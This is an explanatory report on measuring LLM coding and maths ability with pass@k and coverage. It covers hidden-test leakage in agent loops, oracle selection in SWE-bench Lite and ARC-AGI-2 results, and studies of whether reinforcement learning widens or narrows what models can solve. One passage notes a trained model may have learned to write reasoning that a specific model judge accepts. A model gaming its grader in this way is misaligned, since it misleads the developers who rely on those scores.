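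In the experiment on MBPP+, telling a model only whether its program had passed produced about 70% of the gain that came from giving it the details of the failure. After two rounds, the pass-or-fail verdict alone raised GPT-4o's score by 4.7 points, while the details raised it by 6.6. For Claude, the gains were 6.3 and 9.0 points.

*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build the server side of applications, includes an experiment that deliberately gave agents access to verdicts through a tool that ran the final tests on their current version. The tool returned pass or fail and the stage of any failure, such as starting the service or running the tests, but no details about the tests. This raised the success rate, but the benchmark remained difficult. On one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted its work after nine failures, although it could have called the tool again.

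The experiment is sound because it reports this as a separate and stronger protocol. Its score counts a task as solved if the agent finds and submits any passing version, which is useful to someone who already has equally good tests. Comparing that score with scores from agents that worked without the tool would be misleading.

SWE-bench tasks come without a test that exposes the bug. According to *What's in a Benchmark?*, this is closer to how developers work, since they usually have no such test when someone reports a bug. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the repository's tests, because it will grade the solution with the repository's gold-standard tests. The instruction reveals that grading tests exist, but not whether a patch passes them.

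Hiding the tests doesn't limit the number of attempts, and some systems on the main SWE-bench leaderboard make several. A score there may therefore reflect many attempts even if no tests leaked, and a reader can't attribute it to the model alone. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard for comparing models, Bash Only, on which every model uses the same minimal agent.

### Comparing many attempts with one

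A comparison can be unfair even if the system used only information a user would have. HumanEval includes example tests in 161 of its 164 problem descriptions. An agent may use these freely, because a user would have them too.

Kapoor and colleagues examined three agents: Reflexion, LDB and LATS. When a program fails the example tests, each agent tries again with a more elaborate method than a simple retry, such as analysing the failure or exploring alternative programs. In the papers introducing the agents, their developers credited the gains to these methods but did not compare them with simple retries.

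The researchers therefore built simple alternatives. One ran GPT-4 up to five times, gradually raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 and stopping when a program passed the examples. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run than this alternative, and LATS over 50 times as much.

They also reran the agents five times each on all 164 problems and compared the results with the published figures:

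| System | Published accuracy | Average of five reruns |
|---|---|---|
| LDB, starting from Reflexion's programs | 95.1% | 88.9% |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 75.0% | 89.6% |

The LDB paper gave the 75.0% for GPT-4, so its best agent seemed to be 20 points ahead of a single attempt. In the reruns, that agent was slightly behind. Published and rerun results differed for several reasons. The evaluation of LATS used only some of the hidden tests for certain problems, which raised its score by about three points. The LDB paper said its starting programs came from GPT-3.5, but they came from GPT-4. Some papers left out problems that had no example tests. Kapoor and colleagues blame much of this on the lack of a standard evaluation method, more than on mistakes by the agents' developers.

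Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in research on debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per question. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%, so debate was less accurate than voting with the same number of responses.

### The SWE-bench Lite claim

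The best-known result from *Large Language Monkeys* compares systems given different numbers of attempts and relies on tests that a user would not have. Brown and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. They noted that 56% exceeded the best single-attempt result at the time, which was 43% from a system using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

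The 250 attempts at each issue were independent, and the model never saw the test results. The researchers used the tests only for scoring, counting an issue as solved if any of its 250 patches passed. Without the tests, choosing a patch at random for each issue would have solved about 15.9% of issues.

Brown and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that software tests check answers automatically. A system could run all 250 patches through the repository's tests and submit one that passes, just as a mathematician can use Lean to check proofs. On this view, finding the correct patch is a solved problem, so higher coverage leads directly to a higher success rate.

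The tests that fail with the bug present and pass once it is fixed come from the same code change as the fix, so a developer facing a new bug usually doesn't have them yet. The older tests can reject a patch that breaks something else, but the program usually passes them with the bug still in it, so a patch that does nothing would usually pass them too.

The comparison does hold for a team that writes a thorough test for each bug before anyone tries to fix it. Even then, SWE-bench's tests accept some wrong patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 that had passed.

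The oracle gap is 56 − 15.9 = 40.1 points, and a selector would have to close 27.1 of them, or 68%, to match the 43% system. In Hu's comparison on LiveCodeBench, tests written by a model closed 23% of the gap, while public tests supplied with the task closed 69%. If a selector had closed 23% of the gap here, the system would have solved about 25% of the issues. This is a rough guide, because Hu's results are for different tasks and pools of only five, and picking one good patch out of 250 may well be harder.

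Brown and colleagues also made a more modest claim about cost, which needs the same correction:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for all 300 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

All three models used the same agent software, and the DeepSeek attempts were much cheaper. But the 29.62% is again coverage. A selector would have to close 59% of the gap between DeepSeek's single-attempt score and its five-attempt coverage to match GPT-4o, and 79% to match Claude. Selection would also add to the cost. At the same price per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts at every issue would cost $540, nearly 14 times as much as GPT-4o's single attempts.

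The paper states k, the number of attempts, each time it makes the comparison. But a reader could miss that 43% is the accuracy of submitted patches, while reaching 56% requires tests that a user normally wouldn't have.

### Any of 250 answers, or the best two

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids with their transformed versions, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the official contest, the solver can submit two final answers, and at least one must be correct.

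In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI used the benchmark to test a search method that combines several models. Its paper *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes how the models wrote each rule as a Python program, either starting afresh or improving an earlier program. The software favoured programs that reproduced more of the example transformations, which was legitimate because the examples come with the puzzle.

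The system made up to 250 model calls on each of 120 public puzzles. Sakana AI then counted a puzzle as solved if any of the programs produced the correct new grid:

| Method | Any correct among 250 | Two answers chosen by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts by o4-mini | 23% | Not reported |
| New search method with o4-mini | 27.5% | Not reported |
| New search method with three models | Over 30% | 19.2% |

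The search ran without the answer key, which was used afterwards to choose among the resulting programs. When Sakana AI instead chose two programs per puzzle with a simple rule, preferring those that did well on the examples and came late in the search, the score was 19.2%, or 23 puzzles. A score over 30% means at least 36 puzzles, so on 13 or more puzzles the search had found a correct program that the rule did not choose.

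Sakana AI disclosed all this. It said it wanted to measure the search's potential separately from the choice of an answer, and that the contest normally uses the stricter standard. The first column is a fair comparison for that purpose because every method had 250 calls. But it doesn't show that three models would have submitted more correct answers than one, because the company gave no two-answer score for the other methods.

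People who repeat the result can easily leave out the qualification. VentureBeat reported in a headline that teams of models "outperform individual LLMs by 30%". The 30% could be the share of puzzles with at least one correct program, or the relative improvement from 23% to 30%. Both figures depend on using the answer key to choose among 250 answers, which the headline doesn't mention.

Comparisons with contest entries are also risky. ARC Prize reports that the winner of its 2025 contest reached about 24%. Sakana AI's system would rank above that winner if judged by the 30% figure and below it if judged by the 19.2% figure. Neither ranking is reliable, because the winner worked under the contest's constraints, while Sakana AI ran its system on the public puzzles with commercial models.

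Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard handles a similar combination better. It lists each agent's accuracy alongside an "any agent" score, which counts a task as solved if at least one agent solved it. According to the page, this score indicates how much of the benchmark remains unsolved. The label makes it hard to mistake the score for the accuracy of an agent that someone could buy or run.

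### Why the mistake keeps happening

The mistake is easy to make in mathematics and programming because some of their checkers really are available when a system is in use. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that used a checker to accept or reject a model's work. Eight used proof checkers, and the other 12 relied mostly on software tests or on models as judges. Researchers often call all of these "verifiers", and some also use the word for reward models that only rank answers. They can then apply an argument that is sound for a proof checker to a hidden test suite without anyone noticing that a user can't run the suite.

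The name "pass@k" adds to the confusion because it gives the number of attempts but not who judges them. The SPoC team's older term, "oracle success rate", would have led readers to ask who does. The same name can also have two meanings in one article. In Sakana AI's report, "Pass@250" counts a puzzle as solved if any of 250 programs is right, while "Pass@2" means that the system chose two programs to submit. Under the definition used for Codex, pass@2 would involve only two attempts and no selection. Sakana's 19.2% Pass@2 score is closer to AlphaCode's 10@k, with two submissions instead of ten.

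Coverage also never falls as k grows, so a chart of it always looks like progress. Accuracy can't fall in a loop that stops at the first right answer either, because further rounds only change wrong answers. A researcher can't tell from such a result that the method may be useless. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of review appeared to gain 14 points on CommonSenseQA when it stopped at the first right answer, but lost 34 when the model had to decide for itself when to stop.

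The mistake takes very little code. The grading function already exists, and calling it inside the loop is a convenient way to avoid wasting money on solved tasks. Huang and colleagues add that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent sections. An evaluator can prevent the problem by running the system on a computer without the key and grading its saved submissions elsewhere. A system that needs the key to finish will then fail visibly.

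### Could a better selector reach the coverage?

Researchers who report coverage often defend it as a forecast of what better selectors could achieve. Sakana AI makes this argument about its gap of over ten points, and suggests better reward models and model judges as ways to close it. The argument is correct in that coverage is the most a selector could score on the same pool, but only experiments can show how close a selector could get to that limit.

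One test is to improve the checker and leave the system that makes the attempts unchanged. Tao and colleagues did this by replacing Qwen's tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the same repair model's success rate rose from 57.3% to 65.3%. This supports the defence, because part of what looked like a limit of the repair model was due to bad tests. However, the feedback also changed the patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

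Another check is to measure the accuracy of the answers a system selects itself at several values of k. AlphaCode's score kept rising up to a million attempts, but Brown and colleagues' best selector on MATH barely improved after 100. The selectors they tried therefore couldn't turn most of the extra coverage on MATH into correct final answers.

A later high score doesn't confirm the forecast by itself. According to *What's in a Benchmark?*, two systems had scored about 60% on SWE-bench Lite with submitted patches by the end of June 2025. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had needed 250 attempts and the hidden tests to reach 56%. But both systems used newer and stronger models, so their scores are little evidence of how well anyone could have selected from the original attempts. The better of the two entries built only on DeepSeek V3, a later model from the same company, scored 36.67%. Two entries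 are weak evidence, but they give no sign that systems could select answers as well on their own as with the hidden tests.

The defence is strongest when its supporters can say what evidence a better selector would use. For a software bug, the missing evidence is a good test, and the trained Qwen model could 62% of the time write one that rejected the faulty program and accepted the reference fix. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder to assess. If a right program and a wrong one both reproduce every example, a selector would need some other reason to prefer the right one, such as a simpler rule.

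## Reading coverage as a sign of what training could bring out

Developers usually have an answer key while training a model, even if its users never will. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses that key to reward correct answers, but it can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. Coverage may therefore show what training could make reliable, even on tasks where no current selector would find the one correct attempt.

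### A task solved once in 200 attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and a developer trains it with GRPO, a widely used method. In each round, the model attempts the problem eight times, and software gives each attempt a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average of the eight scores from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the scores' standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

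If only one of the eight attempts is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing directly from that round.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and each round of training samples eight attempts. All eight will be wrong with probability 0.995^8, or 96%, so only about one round in 25 helps. Over 30 rounds, the chance of at least one right answer is 70%. Once the model has learned from a success, others should follow faster. If the success rate rises to 5%, a third of rounds will contain a right answer. By contrast, a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts has only a 0.2% chance of yielding a right answer in 30 rounds. Pass@k at a few hundred attempts therefore gives a rough idea of which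 problems reinforcement learning can work on directly.

Practice on other problems can also help, because it changes the same model. Suppose a task takes 15 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 33,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is under 1%. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the long task 46% of the time. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training agents to search for information, reports a gain of this kind. Its training data excluded any question that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, yet the trained model could answer some of them.

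One success in 200 can lead people to make three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has produced a right answer | A saved attempt that passes a reliable check and has sound working |
| Training can make the model reliable at the task | A training run, followed by pass@1 on new attempts |
| The model can do the task now | Pass@1, or selected accuracy if the system chooses its own answer |

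For this problem, one sound solution shows that the model has produced the answer. The model can't yet do the task usefully, because a user who takes one attempt will get a wrong answer 99.5% of the time. The claim about training is a forecast, and to test it for a whole type of task, a developer needs problems that the model wasn't trained on.

### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to ask whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They used mathematics, programming and questions about images to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

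The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed the pattern in 2024, but they had tested only one model on two benchmarks.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept another 821 for testing:

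| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which the model acts repeatedly and gets feedback, might overcome this limit.

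Their evidence that training did not widen coverage is stronger than their evidence that training narrowed it. Across the six training algorithms they compared, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. The clearest loss came with longer training. By step 450, pass@256 had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 problems.

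The table also shows that coverage was a poor guide to how much the model would improve with training. After 450 steps, training had closed 57% of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256 on the training problems, but only 31% on the test problems. Each training problem had come up about 29 times by then, so a problem with a success rate of one in 200 would have had roughly a 69% chance of being solved at least once, even if that rate had never risen.

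The limit does not apply to every kind of training. Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, meaning one trained on solutions written by a stronger model. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tried.

### Checking for lucky answers

Because guessing raises pass@k at large k, a base model could overtake a trained one through luck. But Yue and colleagues also saw base models overtake trained ones in programming, where guessing rarely works. In mathematics, they read the working for problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23.

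For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18 of the 30. Among the rarely solved problems, the base model produced a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

These checks suggest that base models can solve some hard problems properly, but the numbers are small, and flawed working is easy to miss. One of the two solutions the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning contains two mistakes that cancel out. The problem gives how many residents of a town own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The model's final method is right, but it uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one total and 805 instead of 905 for another. Both are 100 too low, so their difference is still 1,119, which leads to the correct answer, 73.

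### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. It uses the pass@k formula, but c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If 20 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only two of those have correct reasoning, pass@100 is 87% and CoT-Pass@100 is 19%.

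They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller DeepSeek model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

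Wen and colleagues explain that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Rewarding right answers therefore tends to reinforce sound reasoning, even though the software never checks the reasoning itself. After 400 training steps, their model almost always answered many of its training questions correctly, but on a typical one of these, about 30% of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

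The judge is the weak point. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that this particular judge accepts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even rare false positives could change the result.

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, which instead requires a minimum success rate on each problem. On unfamiliar probability problems, the base model was far ahead at large k, but its coverage fell sharply when a problem counted only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct.

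Programming tests avoid both lucky answers and disputes about reasoning, but results on them conflict. Wen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning kept its lead at large k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, but Yue and colleagues found the opposite with other models. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports a lasting gain in programming, still 5 points at k = 128. The gain it reports on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, which the paper attributes to the small range of possible answers.

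### Where training loses coverage

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the crossover "pass@k inversion" and argues that the losses fall mainly on "boundary" problems. The base model solves these in under 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256 attempts. Their success rates therefore lie between about 0.2% and 10%, a range that includes a problem solved once in 200 attempts.

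A round in which every attempt fails doesn't itself push the model towards a wrong answer. But learning from easier problems can change the model in ways that make a rare solution even rarer before it appears in any round. If Zhou is right, training is most likely to leave the model unable to solve the problems on which high coverage seemed most promising.

Zhou's remedy first has the original model attempt each problem eight times. Training proceeds as usual unless all eight attempts fail, in which case a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. Averaged over three runs, this raised pass@1 on the test problems to 29.0%, from 25.1% with ordinary GRPO, and pass@256 to 73.0%, from 68.3%. A problem that the original model solves once in 200 attempts would usually get the penalty, which is meant to preserve that success rate rather than raise it.

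These figures need independent confirmation. The paper reports 654 boundary problems lost under ordinary GRPO but only 201 lost among all problems. On two benchmarks, its pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou describes a separate run of 1,000 steps. The probability of an all-wrong round follows from arithmetic, but the claim that losses concentrate on boundary problems depends on this data.

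### Adding a few solutions from outside

Researchers can show a model how to solve problems that it never solves itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used coverage to decide which problems needed this help. In each of three rounds, the model made up to 256 attempts at every training problem. The researchers then chose 10 problems that it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it had just failed to solve. The model learned from a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20 problems before GRPO training on problems of suitable difficulty.

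These averages come from their results for five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 48.5% |
| With worked solutions and a curriculum | 17.5% | 58.8% |

Training can therefore raise both scores, but the result is not evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone, since the worked solutions came from another model. Pass@256 barely changed in the ordinary runs, consistent with Yue and colleagues' main finding.

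Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of the 538 problems left unsolved in 256 attempts before training became solvable. That count is less certain than the averages, because for one model the pass@256 scores imply 53 such problems, but the paper counts 86.

### Gains and losses problem by problem

A change in coverage can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) therefore sorts problems into four groups, according to whether the model solved them before training, after training, both or neither. Yue and colleagues' lists of solved problems can be sorted in the same way, as can the results of *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write conditions that a program's output must meet:

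| Problems | Solved by both | Only before | Only after | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 (30) | 19 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Yue and colleagues, part of LiveCodeBench (51) | 19 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| *AuXSpec* (about 300) | About 256 | 1 | 33 | 10 |

In the *AuXSpec* experiment, the trained model's pass@8 (88.2%) was higher than the starting model's pass@256 (85.7%). This is strong evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent.

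*What Broke & Why* (2026) supports that rule with a test on Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test was a single 30-problem AIME set, the drop was one problem.

The effect of reinforcement learning can also depend on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a partly trained model, but lowered it when the model had first trained on worked examples. This is not a general rule, because the *AuXSpec* model had also trained on examples first.

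### Pass@k as a training goal

A developer could also train a model to maximise pass@k itself. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that the measure is useful for diagnosis but may be unsuitable as a training goal. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 shows that the model can reach right answers but seldom does. Training on pass@k has problems both when success is rare and when it is common.

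For a task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises it by this many times as much:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

On any one task, training on pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction as training on pass@1, but with a different strength. With k = 8:

| Success rate | Pass@8 | Strength of the push, relative to pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 7.7 |
| 10% | 57% | 3.8 |
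| 50% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

At a success rate of one in 200, the push is nearly eight times as strong in theory, but 96% of rounds contain no success to learn from and so produce no push. At a success rate of 50%, the push almost disappears because pass@8 is already close to 100%, although a user who takes one answer would still get a wrong one half the time.

Yu's result about direction applies to one task at a time. Across many tasks, the updates differ in strength, which shifts training from tasks the model usually solves towards those it seldom solves, as supporters of the method want. Pass@k is also a sensible training goal for some products. If a system will always run eight attempts through a proof checker, pass@8 is its success rate. But for a system that submits a single attempt, training on pass@8 would stop too soon.

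### Does coverage predict the result of training?

Coverage has been a good predictor of how well whole models perform after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained many versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B on different sets of worked solutions, then gave them reinforcement learning and compared their final pass@1 in mathematics. Ranking the versions by pass@64 before reinforcement learning gave a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with the final order, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking them by pass@1 gave 0.69 to 0.78. Some versions had trained on the same solutions many times, which raised their pass@1 at first but left them with less to gain from reinforcement learning.

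*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found a similar relationship among checkpoints saved during a model's initial training. A developer can use such results to decide which checkpoint to train further, but the results don't show which tasks the model will learn to do reliably.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested task by task whether coverage forecasts what training brings out. The study covers 18 training runs from two 1.5-billion-parameter base models and focuses on competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts. Ranking these problems by success rate gives the same order as ranking them by true pass@k, so the study tests coverage directly.

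The table gives rank correlations with the average improvement in pass@1 on each problem. The last row is the highest correlation that any forecast could be expected to reach, given the random variation between runs:

| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Success rate of a larger related model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Estimated maximum | 0.95 | 0.91 |

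By Duan's method, the base model's success rate accounts for only about 4% of the predictable variation for the first model and 10% for the second. It predicts final pass@1 better, with a correlation of 0.57 for the DeepSeek model, partly because problems that start out slightly easier tend to stay easier.

The improvements were also small, with average gains on these problems ranging from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points across the ten runs of the Qwen model. Every problem started below 10%, so the average success rate was under 18% even after the best run. The model had produced right answers to all of these problems, but training had not made it reliable on them as a group.

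Duan's main analysis leaves out problems on which the Qwen model often failed to finish with an answer, because training can correct that without making the model better at mathematics. Fewer unfinished answers might also explain some of the gains in Cai and colleagues' experiment, where none of the five models started above 3.3% on either AIME test. Duan's results cover only small models and mathematics. They also exclude problems that the base model never solved, so they can't show whether one success in 256 attempts is a better sign than none.

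Different training runs from the same base model mostly improved the same problems, but gains from the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25. The best predictor of a new run's gains was a single earlier run from the same base model, with a correlation of 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measurement of the base model itself. A developer who already has one trained version can measure its gains on each problem with a few dozen attempts and use them to predict what another run will improve.
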